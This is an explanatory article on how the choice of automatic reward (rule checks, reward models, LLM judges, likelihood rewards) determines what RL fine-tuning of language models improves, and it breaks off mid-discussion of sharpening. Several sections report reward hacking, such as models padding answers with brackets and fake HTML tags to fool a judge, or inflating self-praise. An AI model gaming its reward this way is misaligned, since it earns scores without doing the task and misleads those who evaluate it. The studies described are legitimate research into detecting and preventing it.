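# How the choice of automatic reward determines which capabilities fine-tuning improves

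## How an automatic reward changes a language model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token, given the text before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the network to predict the next token in very large quantities of existing text. The pretrained model continues a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training or fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides this stage into supervised training on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

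Preference tuning and reinforcement learning both depend on scores for complete answers, and a training run needs more scores than people can supply. One pass through 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 answers each, requires more than nine million. Developers therefore automate the scoring. An automatic reward is any score that a model's answer receives during training without a person rating that answer. Researchers disagree about how much the choice of reward matters. Some think it determines which skills improve, while others think the base model and the training data have more influence.

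### Sampling, scoring and updating

Yang, Jiang and colleagues found in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) that the dominant methods in current practice do not use a second network to estimate how well an answer is going. The best known of these methods is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several answers to a prompt, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities so that the answers differ. The reward scores each answer. Training then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it.

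The size of the push is the group-relative advantage. For answer i in a group of n, with rewards r₁ to rₙ:

advantage of i = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … rₙ) / standard deviation of r₁ … rₙ

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and each answer receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

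This calculation removes the scale of the reward, so a judge that marks from 1 to 10 changes the model as strongly as a rule that returns 0 or 1. It also magnifies small differences. Four answers with scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 have exactly the same advantages as four answers of which one passed a test and three failed, even if the extra tenth of a point is noise. Some researchers omit the division because, as Lambert explains, it gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail, although omitting it weakens the signal from hard problems that only one or two samples solve.

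The second feature is that every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whether or not it helped earn the score (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). If an answer scores well because of one correct step, training also makes its length, tone and opening phrase more likely. Over many prompts, the effects on these incidental traits should average out, unless the traits correlate with a high score.

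### The KL penalty and the distribution it leads to

A model that pursues a reward without limit can drift a long way from ordinary language. Developers often add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training. With π for the tuned model, π₀ for the reference, x for the prompt and y for the answer, training tries to maximise

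average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price of moving away. This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point:

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal model, π⋆, gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, the objective can be rewritten as −β times the divergence between π and π⋆, plus β log Z(x), which does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π⋆ maximizes the objective.

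When one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. A pass-or-fail reward multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so their relative proportions stay as they were in the reference model. An answer with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. This is one reason to ask how much any reward can add to what the base model already contains.

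Real training only approximates this solution, and many developers now change the objective. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the penalty slows learning and that several recent recipes omit it for rule-based rewards. They warn that omitting it is riskier with reward models and LLM judges because it can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Without a penalty, any model that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers maximizes the objective.

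### Training on pairs

Developers can use the same scores in a simpler way. They sample two or more answers to a prompt, keep a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring one, and train on the pair. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the solution above. Rearranged, that solution expresses the reward of an answer as β log(π⋆/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers share a prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains goes into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of pairwise choice, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer over another is σ(difference in their rewards), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a better answer b and a worse answer w, the loss to minimise is

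−log σ( β log[π(b | x)/π₀(b | x)] − β log[π(w | x)/π₀(w | x)] )

Each training step pushes the probability of the better answer up and that of the worse answer down, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. The loss depends only on the gap between the two. Lambert describes a common side effect in which both probabilities fall, but the worse answer's falls further, so probability moves to answers outside the pair.

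DPO needs no sampling during training, and most popular datasets for it now consist of pairs of responses that a strong language model has rated. Skipping sampling has a drawback, because the pairs may come from other models or from an earlier version of the one being trained. In several comparisons that Lambert reviews, DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning. Pairing also discards information, because the labels "better" and "worse" don't record how far apart the two responses were.

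### Rules, reward models and judges

A rule-based reward, or verifier, is a score from a fixed program. The program may compare a final answer with the known one, run code against unit tests, or count the words in a reply. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Even a simple verifier often checks two things. Ackermann and colleagues explain that in mathematics, one term commonly checks whether the answer is correct and another checks whether it is inside the tags the program uses to find it. A model can therefore gain reward by learning to use the tags.

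A reward model is a network trained on preference data, typically pairs of answers in which people or another model have marked the better one. It is often a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training fits these scores to the Bradley–Terry formula, so a gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. The scores have no meaningful zero, since adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the group-relative advantage.

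An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. Developers can change its standards by rewriting the prompt, with no new training data, and many supply a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *AutoRule* (2025), a judge marks each criterion 0 or 1, and the average becomes part of the reward. The paper calls this a rule-based reward, but the marking is done by a language model, which can misjudge in ways a word counter cannot. According to Yang and colleagues, judges are known to be sensitive to the order in which answers appear, to favor long answers, and to be unreliable on difficult factual questions. A reward model may share some of these faults, but it acquires them from its preference data, so a finding about one kind of scorer needs separate testing on the other.

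### Two rewards made from probabilities

Rewards can also come from a language model's probabilities directly. Two quite different designs go under similar names.

The reference-likelihood reward requires a known good answer for each prompt. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability, or log probability, that it then gives to the known answer. Reasoning that makes this answer easier to predict gets a higher reward. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) replace the answer in a sampled response with the reference answer, so the model's own answer doesn't affect the score. They then run the text through the model again to get the probability of each reference token.

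The reward also depends on how the token probabilities are combined into one number. Yu and colleagues give the example of a three-token answer with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, while the mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. They chose the mean because the product reacts too strongly to a single unexpected token, such as a synonym. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of the reward and notes that the plain probability of the reference answer equals the average score an exact-match verifier would give if the model answered many times after the same reasoning. The logarithm of that probability does not equal this average, but it still separates answers whose probabilities are all close to zero.

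The self-likelihood reward is the probability, usually as a logarithm, that the model or a frozen copy of it gives to the model's own answer, so it needs no reference answer. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that when the reward is the reference model's own log-probability, the optimal KL-regularised model is the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalised. With β at 1, each probability is squared before renormalising, so three possible answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would end at about 78%, 20% and 2%.

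Rewarding a model for answers it already finds likely keeps those answers in the same order of likelihood but shifts probability from the rest to the most likely one. Researchers call this sharpening. It can raise accuracy, because a model that gives the right answer a probability of only 60%, but ranks it first, will produce it more often after training. If the most likely answer is wrong, sharpening makes the error more frequent. Tomihari and Sato show that the gain in true quality depends on how closely quality and self-likelihood vary together across the model's answers.

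Unlike self-likelihood, a reward based on a reference answer uses information from outside the model, so we can infer little about one from results for the other. The terminology obscures this difference, because Yu and colleagues call their reward an intrinsic probability although it depends on reference answers, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues reserve "intrinsic" for rewards that need no correct answer. Self-likelihood also favours shorter answers when it is measured as the probability of the whole answer, because each extra token can only lower that probability. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes this automatic penalty and can change which answer scores best.

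### One request, three rewards

An invented example shows how much these rewards can differ. A user asks a model to explain, in exactly three sentences, why ice floats, and the model writes four answers. The self-likelihood reward is the average log-probability per token under a frozen copy of the model, and values closer to zero mean more predictable text. The rule returns 1 for exactly three sentences and 0 otherwise. The judge scores accuracy and clarity from 1 to 10, and its prompt does not mention the number of sentences. Each advantage appears in brackets after its score.

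| Answer | Self-likelihood | Rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: five sentences that repeat "ice is lighter than water" | −0.4 (+1.60) | 0 (−0.58) | 4 (−0.45) |
| B: three sentences with almost no explanation | −1.2 (−0.53) | 1 (+1.73) | 2 (−1.34) |
| C: four clear sentences on how freezing water expands | −1.0 (0.00) | 0 (−0.58) | 8 (+1.34) |
| D: seven sentences, correct but oddly worded | −1.4 (−1.07) | 0 (−0.58) | 6 (+0.45) |

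Self-likelihood reinforces the repetitive answer A, the rule reinforces the empty but compliant B, and the judge reinforces C and, less strongly, D. When the scores are turned into preference pairs for DPO, the judge ranks C above B, with the widest gap of any pair, while the rule ranks B above C. Training on this pair would therefore push the model in opposite directions depending on which reward ranked it.

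None of the four answers is both informative and three sentences long, so no reward could reinforce such an answer. More samples or a better starting model might have produced one. The example isolates the effect of the reward better than most published comparisons, which change the prompts along with the reward.

### How researchers measure the result

The reward earned during training is a poor measure of success, because a model can also score highly by exploiting it. Researchers therefore test tuned models on separate tasks. Since sampled answers vary, careful studies average accuracy, the share of problems answered correctly, over several attempts. Yu and colleagues sampled sixteen answers per problem on the small AIME 2024 mathematics set.

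Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is about 96%. Two models can rank differently depending on k. For example, a tuned model might solve one problem 90% of the time and another never, while its base model solves them 30% and 5% of the time. The tuned model then has the higher average pass@1, 45% to 17.5%, but the lower average pass@64, 50% to about 98%. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model answers correctly, while pass@k at large k measures how many problems it can solve at all. Pass@k at large k is less informative when answers are easy to guess, since enough attempts at a multiple-choice question will include the right letter.

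Open-ended answers have no answer key to check against, so researchers commonly report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a judge compared a tuned model's answers with its base model's on 999 prompts, with the order of the answers randomised. The tuned model won 508 times, or 50.9%. With that many comparisons, chance alone would commonly move the win rate by a percentage point or two, so this is effectively a tie.

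A win rate reflects the judge's biases, including its bias toward longer answers. To calculate a length-controlled win rate, researchers fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices from which system wrote each answer and how much the answers differ in length, then calculate what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. This lowers the win rate of a system that wins mostly by writing more. The correction does not cover headings, bullet points or a confident tone. When a similar judge supplied the training reward, the test may also give higher scores for the same habits that training instilled.

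## The view that the reward decides which skills improve

Training raises the probability of answers that outscore other answers to the same prompt. Some researchers think this largely explains which skills improve. Only differences between answers that change the score can direct the update, and they do so whether or not the developers intended it.

### Learning from differences in score

In GRPO, a prompt contributes nothing when all its sampled answers earn the same reward. On average, this also holds for methods that skip the comparison within a group. Basic policy-gradient training multiplies each answer's reward by ∇log π(y | x), the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that answer more likely. If every answer earns the same reward c, the average update is

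c · Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = c · Σ ∇π(y | x) = c · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to one, so training cannot raise all of them at once. Shen and colleagues use the same identity to show that rewards earned before a token do not affect the expected update for that token.

Developers already act on this. The Allen Institute for AI trained the open models described in *Olmo 3* (2025) with a method that discards prompts whose answers all receive the same reward and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The training loss then fluctuated much less. For one set of runs, the team also removed mathematics problems that the base model solved in all eight attempts.

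The second half of the argument concerns traits that happen to accompany a high score. In the exact solution with a KL penalty, the share of answers with a given trait changes as the penalty β falls:

d(share with the trait) / d(1/β) = covariance of the trait and the reward

Suppose half of a model's answers pass a test, and 60% of the passing answers but 40% of the failing ones begin by restating the question. Before training, half of all answers begin this way. If training leaves only passing answers, in their original proportions, the share rises to 60% but no higher. If a reward model instead gives extra points for restating the question, the share can approach 100%.

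*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that a single GRPO update with a reward for correctness alone moved Qwen3-8B toward its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length instead of answering directly. The experiment sampled 20 answers to each of 256 questions and computed each answer's advantage within a group of five. A correct answer's advantage is +2.0 if it is the only correct one in its group and +0.5 if four are correct, while a wrong answer's is −0.5 and −2.0 respectively. Correct answers with larger advantages resembled the thinking mode more, and so did wrong answers with smaller penalties. Thinking-like answers therefore came more often from groups with few correct answers, where GRPO reinforces correct answers most and penalizes wrong ones least.

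### What each reward should improve and damage

The argument yields a prediction for each kind of reward.

| Reward | What separates high scores from low | Should improve | Should damage or leave unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer match or unit test | A correct final result | Accuracy on checkable tasks | Clarity, tone, and the soundness of reasoning that ends correctly by luck |
| Format or word-count check | Meeting the stated constraint | Compliance with such constraints | The content of the answer |
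| Reward model | Resemblance to answers that raters preferred | The kind of answer in its preference data | Constraints it cannot detect |
| LLM judge | Criteria in its prompt, as far as it can assess them | Those criteria | Accuracy, where a wrong answer can fool it |
| Reference-likelihood | Reasoning that makes the known answer predictable | Reasoning toward known answers | The wording and format of the model's own final answer |
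| Self-likelihood | Text the model already finds likely | Reliability, where its likeliest answer is right | Accuracy, where its likeliest answer is wrong |

An unrewarded skill can deteriorate because all of a model's skills share the same parameters. An update that improves algebra may change how the model writes letters, and without a KL penalty or a score for letters, nothing corrects the change. In GRPO, a verifier's scores stop producing updates once every sampled answer passes, because the scores are then equal, while a reward model's scores continue to produce them because two answers rarely get exactly the same score.

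### Separate runs from one base model

The Olmo 3 RL-Zero runs come close to the experiment needed to test this view. The team started each run from the same 7-billion-parameter base model, with no supervised training or preference tuning in between. One run used mathematics problems and an answer check, another used code and unit tests, a third used instructions and a program that checks whether the model followed them, and a fourth used general chat scored by an LLM judge. A fifth run mixed all of these.

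*Olmo 3* gives benchmark results for the mathematics run on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Accuracy rose steeply in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that, and pass@32 rose as well. A later version of the run levelled off at about 50% accuracy. It outperformed the first mainly because the team allowed longer answers and stopped excluding answers that ran over the limit, neither of which changes what the reward measures. For the code, instruction-following and mixed runs, the Olmo team plots only the reward during training, and the chat reward appears only as one component of the mixed run. The rise in those curves shows only that each run got better at earning its own reward.

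Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested the RL-Zero models independently. They mainly studied the variety of answers, which these models largely retained, but also measured accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model answered 56% correctly at the first attempt and the RL-Zero models between 49% and 61%. At least one run therefore made the model worse at this task, and the best gained only five percentage points, but the range does not identify which runs these were. The gains are smaller than the steep rise on AIME, though the two evaluations may not be comparable, because the Olmo team found that prompt wording strongly affects models trained this way.

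On creative writing, the RL-Zero models beat their base model in only about half of the comparisons judged by an LLM. Karouzos and colleagues connect this with the lack of a reward for creative writing. The result fits the view that the reward decides which skills improve, but the figure covers all the RL-Zero models, including the one trained on general chat, where one might have expected some benefit.

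The RL-Zero runs cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the practice material. The Allen Institute's model card for *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* lists a different training dataset for each domain, so a model that improved at mathematics had both received rewards for correct answers and worked through thousands of mathematics problems. As a partial control, the Olmo team trained the base model on the RL-Zero prompts with rewards of 0 or 1 assigned at random. No benchmark improved and some got worse, so exposure to the problems was not enough to improve this model. Random rewards have raised scores in other models, which the Olmo team attributes to test questions that leaked into those models' earlier training.

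*Olmo 3* reports two more cases in which training improved some results and worsened others, as this view predicts. When the team trained a model only on the checkable instructions in IFEval, its score on that benchmark rose, but its results fell on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares open-ended answers. The final reinforcement learning stage of the 7B Instruct model raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 23.5% to 44.3% but lowered it on PopQA, a test of facts about famous and obscure subjects, from 20.7% to 14.1%. The loss was selective, since the model's score on MMLU, a broader test of knowledge, stayed at 69.1%.

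### Scoring chat with a reward model

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) applied the training recipe for mathematical reasoning models to ordinary conversation. They used about 7,500 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. For each request, the model wrote a plan and then a reply, and the reward model Skywork scored only the reply. Most of their models first learned this format from about 6,000 examples written by a stronger model.

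They also trained the same starting model on mathematics problems with an answer check, using the same settings and 120 update steps. They chose problems that a model solved in 20% to 80% of sixteen attempts, so most groups contained both right and wrong answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with written reasoning. MATH-500 measures accuracy on competition problems, and AlpacaEval 2 is a length-controlled win rate. WildBench compares the answers with GPT-4's on a scale from −100 to 100.

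| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Mathematics prompts, answer check | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

Each run improved its own domain and barely changed the other. As with Olmo, the prompts changed along with the reward, and separating their effects would require an experiment that pairs each set of prompts with each reward. LLM judges also produced both chat scores. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, humans favored the reasoning model over one trained with the same reward but without reasoning, by 62% to 38%. The sample is small, and the comparison tests the value of the reasoning rather than of the reward.

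Bhaskar and colleagues also replaced the reward model while keeping the prompts fixed. With ArmoRM, which they consider weaker than Skywork, the model scored −5.9 on WildBench, compared with 38.1 when trained with Skywork. This was below its starting point, although its AlpacaEval 2 score still rose to 43.3. Changing the prompts while keeping Skywork had a smaller effect. The WildBench score was 35.5 with one alternative set and 22.2 with another that contained many mathematics and jailbreak prompts. The size of each effect depends on which alternatives the researchers tried.

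A better reward model, a newer version of Skywork, raised the WildBench score to 40.9, but accuracy on a cleaned version of MMLU fell to 47.7%, from 61.1% before reinforcement learning. This counts against the paper's conclusion that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat. Results also depended on which part of the output the reward model scored. When it scored the plan together with the reply, the average over seven benchmarks dropped from 42.1 to 36.4.

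GRPO training most clearly harmed the ability to follow exact instructions. It lowered the IFEval scores of all four reasoning models that were first trained on supervised examples, by between 6 and 20 points. The researchers attribute this to the reward model, which has difficulty distinguishing answers that follow an instruction such as "do not use commas" from answers that don't. If it scores both kinds alike, training does not favor the answers that follow the instruction.

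Not every result follows the pattern. Chat training raised the MATH-500 score of a non-reasoning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model from 28.8% to 50.6%, although the reward was not based on checking mathematical answers. Part of this gain was recovery, because the supervised stage had lowered the score from 45.2% to 28.8%. The rest of the gain suggests that the reward model favored something that also helps with mathematics, or that training on chat brought out an ability the model already had.

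In a final experiment, the researchers planted a flaw in the reward by adding half a standard deviation to the score of any reply that contained the word "absolutely". At first, 1% of the reasoning model's replies contained it, so only about 8% of groups of eight replies would include at least one. The share of replies containing it reached 15% after 40 steps and 96% after 70. The model without reasoning took longer, reaching 95% by step 100. Habits that the researchers had not planted also grew. After training with the ordinary reward, the share of replies in which the model praised its own answer, for instance as "comprehensive", rose by 22 percentage points in the reasoning model and 11 in the other.

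### Over-optimization under three kinds of reward

The planted word is an artificial case of reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic account in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. When they optimized a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

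Ackermann and colleagues extended the question to rules and LLM judges. Their remedy starts from the idea that a reward which collapses when the model changes slightly probably reflects a quirk of the scorer, since true quality should vary more smoothly. They therefore penalize steepness. With J for the average reward, training maximizes

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This gradient regularization steers training toward regions where small changes in the parameters make little difference to the reward, and it sets no limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. In practice, the program computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. In one experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little beside the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers. The supporting proof assumes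 outputs that vary continuously, which text does not, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

The table shows their results for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. The first row gives a win rate against reference answers, and the other rows give accuracy on GSM8K, which the researchers measured by comparing the models' final answers with the known ones.

| Reward in training | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
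|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| LLM judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Training against the reward model without a penalty achieved almost nothing, which was the sign of hacking. Gradient regularization did best at all three model sizes, and with 3 billion parameters it reached 59.2%, against 52.8% with a KL penalty. The same small GPT model supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the final comparisons, so these gains measure agreement with that model and may not match what people would prefer.

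With the rule and no penalty, a smaller 0.5-billion-parameter model mainly optimized the format reward, which is easier to obtain, and reached 52.1% accuracy. Gradient regularization raised accuracy to 56.2% but made formatting slightly worse, while a KL penalty lowered accuracy to 44.2%.

The researchers also describe a form of hacking on MATH, a harder set of problems, in which the model improves on easy questions at the expense of difficult ones. Their figures support this only in part. Between steps 250 and 1,000 of training without a penalty, accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth of questions, but it fell further on the second-easiest fifth, from 76.2% to 73.9%. Only the easiest fifth improved. Gradient regularization prevented this general decline, and overall accuracy finished at 57.6%, compared with 54.8% without a penalty.

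The LLM judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5, failed most severely. Without a penalty, the trained models learned to fill responses with brackets and invented HTML tags, which earned high scores for wrong answers. The larger model's true accuracy fell to 1.9%, while training the same starting model with the rule brought it to 72.9% on the same problems. A stronger judge would presumably be harder to fool, and the researchers found that a weaker judge with gradient regularization matched the results of a stronger judge without it.

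Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularization may lead a model toward a scorer's mistake if the scorer makes it across a wide range of answers, because the reward there is high and flat. They did not observe this. The choice of reward explains only part of their results. With the same judge, problems and starting model, training ended at 1.9% or 67.8%, depending on how it optimized the score.

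## The view that the base model and the training data matter more

Because training can reinforce only what the model writes, some researchers conclude that post-training mostly draws out abilities learned in pretraining, and that the choice of reward matters less than it seems to. A pretrained model usually has several ways of tackling a problem and uses the best one only some of the time. Any reward that happens to move it toward that one will raise its scores, so quite different rewards can produce similar gains. The possible gain then depends on what the base model learned from its pretraining data.

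### Rewards that ignored the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and no KL penalty. They replaced the usual check for correct answers with weaker or meaningless rewards and kept the other settings the same. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500. The table shows how much this score rose after 300 steps.

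| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | it matches the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the original model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | it matches that most common answer, on questions where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format only | it contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

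Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct labels. Shao and colleagues also lowered the chance of a reward to one in a thousand, at which fewer than 2% of groups of sixteen answers would contain any rewarded answer, and accuracy still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. The wrong-label result is easier to explain. They suggest that many wrong labels were close to the truth, so the answers that matched them contained mostly sound reasoning. That run also used only questions on which the majority answer was wrong, so its prompts differed from those of the other runs.

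Much of the gain came from what the researchers call code reasoning. The model wrote Python in 65% of its answers and then predicted the program's output itself, since it could not run code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. (One table in the paper gives 35% for answers without code, but only 28% fits the overall accuracy.) With every weak or meaningless reward, the share of answers with code rose to roughly 90% or more. On average, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from prose to code.

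Training had the opposite effect on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which came to use code less. It had written code in 92% of its answers, but its accuracy was 61.5% without code and 39.9% with it. The move away from code accounted for 94% of its gain. In both models, training mainly increased the use of whichever method already worked better.

Changing the prompt had some of the same effect. When the researchers made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 64.4% without training, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they then gave the format reward only to answers without Python, the reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The wrong-label reward still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code cannot be the whole explanation. Almost any reward may also encourage the model to repeat itself less.

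With correct labels, code use rose at first and then declined as the model's reasoning in prose became more accurate. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct labels produced clearly the largest gain, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The test has 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

The results did not carry over to other model families. Random and wrong-label rewards mostly either did not change the performance of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models or reduced it, and the two OLMo models improved substantially only with correct labels. The base model clearly determined whether a meaningless reward would help, but the quality of the reward mattered a great deal for models that had no useful behavior to reinforce.

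### How random scores can push in one direction

Shao and colleagues found that clipping, a safeguard built into GRPO, is a source of bias when rewards are random. Without clipping, the average push on the model should be zero, because the score has nothing to do with the answer and so the advantage averages zero for every answer. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. For each token, it divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the answer, and it discards pushes that would move this ratio further outside a fixed range, here 0.8 to 1.2. Once the ratio passes 1.2, GRPO discards upward pushes but keeps downward ones, so the average push is downward. Below 0.8, the average push is upward.

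This range affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token that started at a probability of 0.85 would be pushed down only above 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. A token that started at 0.02 is pushed down once it passes 0.024. Over many updates, the model increasingly favors the behavior that was already most common, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python.

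To test the explanation, the researchers removed clipping in three ways. Random rewards gave no reliable gain in any of them, although some runs improved by chance. The average probability the model gave its tokens rose during training with clipping, whereas it stayed roughly level without it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, meaning how widely it spreads its probability, and extracts no information from the reward.

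In 2025 Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism behind the gains from random rewards to future work. In their February 2026 revision, they present clipping bias as the explanation and add that the random rewards behind such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The original version referred to eliciting strong mathematical reasoning and did not include this warning.

### Whether the models remembered the test

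Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen's training data included test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problem exactly on LiveMathBench, a newer set. Qwen exactly completed 20% of AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025.

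They also found that the starting accuracy was misleadingly low because Qwen's official chat template, the standard text wrapped around each question, sharply reduced the base models' accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the accuracy it had without the template.

To remove memory from the comparison, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained on 700 of each length. The answers often had many decimal places, so an exact-match reward would almost never have paid out. They used a graded reward instead. For a model's answer a and the true answer b,

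reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid division by zero. If the true answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75. With this reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most marginal gains, which faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. A reward for being wrong quickly ruined performance.

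Clipping may connect the two explanations, because it favors high-probability tokens and the tokens of a memorized answer have high probabilities. In the ten-step arithmetic problems, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, which gives a clipping range of 0.4 to 0.6. Random updates rarely move the probability outside that range, so clipping introduces little bias.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, the presence of test questions in the pretraining data, is the main cause of the gains from meaningless rewards. Their evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 is very strong. Their arithmetic experiment is less decisive because its problems, besides being new, require long decimal calculations and leave little choice of method. A model with a useful method that it rarely used would therefore have less opportunity to benefit from it. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B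 stays accurate when they change the numbers in familiar problems, which recall of stored answers cannot explain. However, when they retold the problems with a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have learned solution templates that fit the benchmark closely, which is more than memorizing answers but less than a general skill.

Follow-up studies have not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* suggests that its training questions do not overlap with Qwen's, but Wu and colleagues' evidence concerns the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates the switch from reasoning to recall in particular layers of the network. It counts a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterward, but any question the model had learned to solve rather than recall would also meet this criterion.

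If contamination explains the gains, the base model still affects the benchmark score more than the reward does, but the score is weak evidence of mathematical ability. The random-reward control in *Olmo 3* improved no benchmark, which suggests that the gains disappear when developers keep test questions out of pretraining.

### Sharpening and its limits

A theoretical argument for this view does not depend on Qwen. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that training a model on its own judgments cannot create information the model lacks, but can still improve it because the model can contain knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. Computing the probability of a finished answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known.

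For example, suppose an answer can begin with token A, which has a probability of 0.6, or token B, which has a probability of 0.4. The most likely continuation has a probability of 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. A program that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and produces an answer with a total probability of 0.18. The answer that starts with B has a total probability of 0.36, but the program never produces it because it rejects B at the first step.

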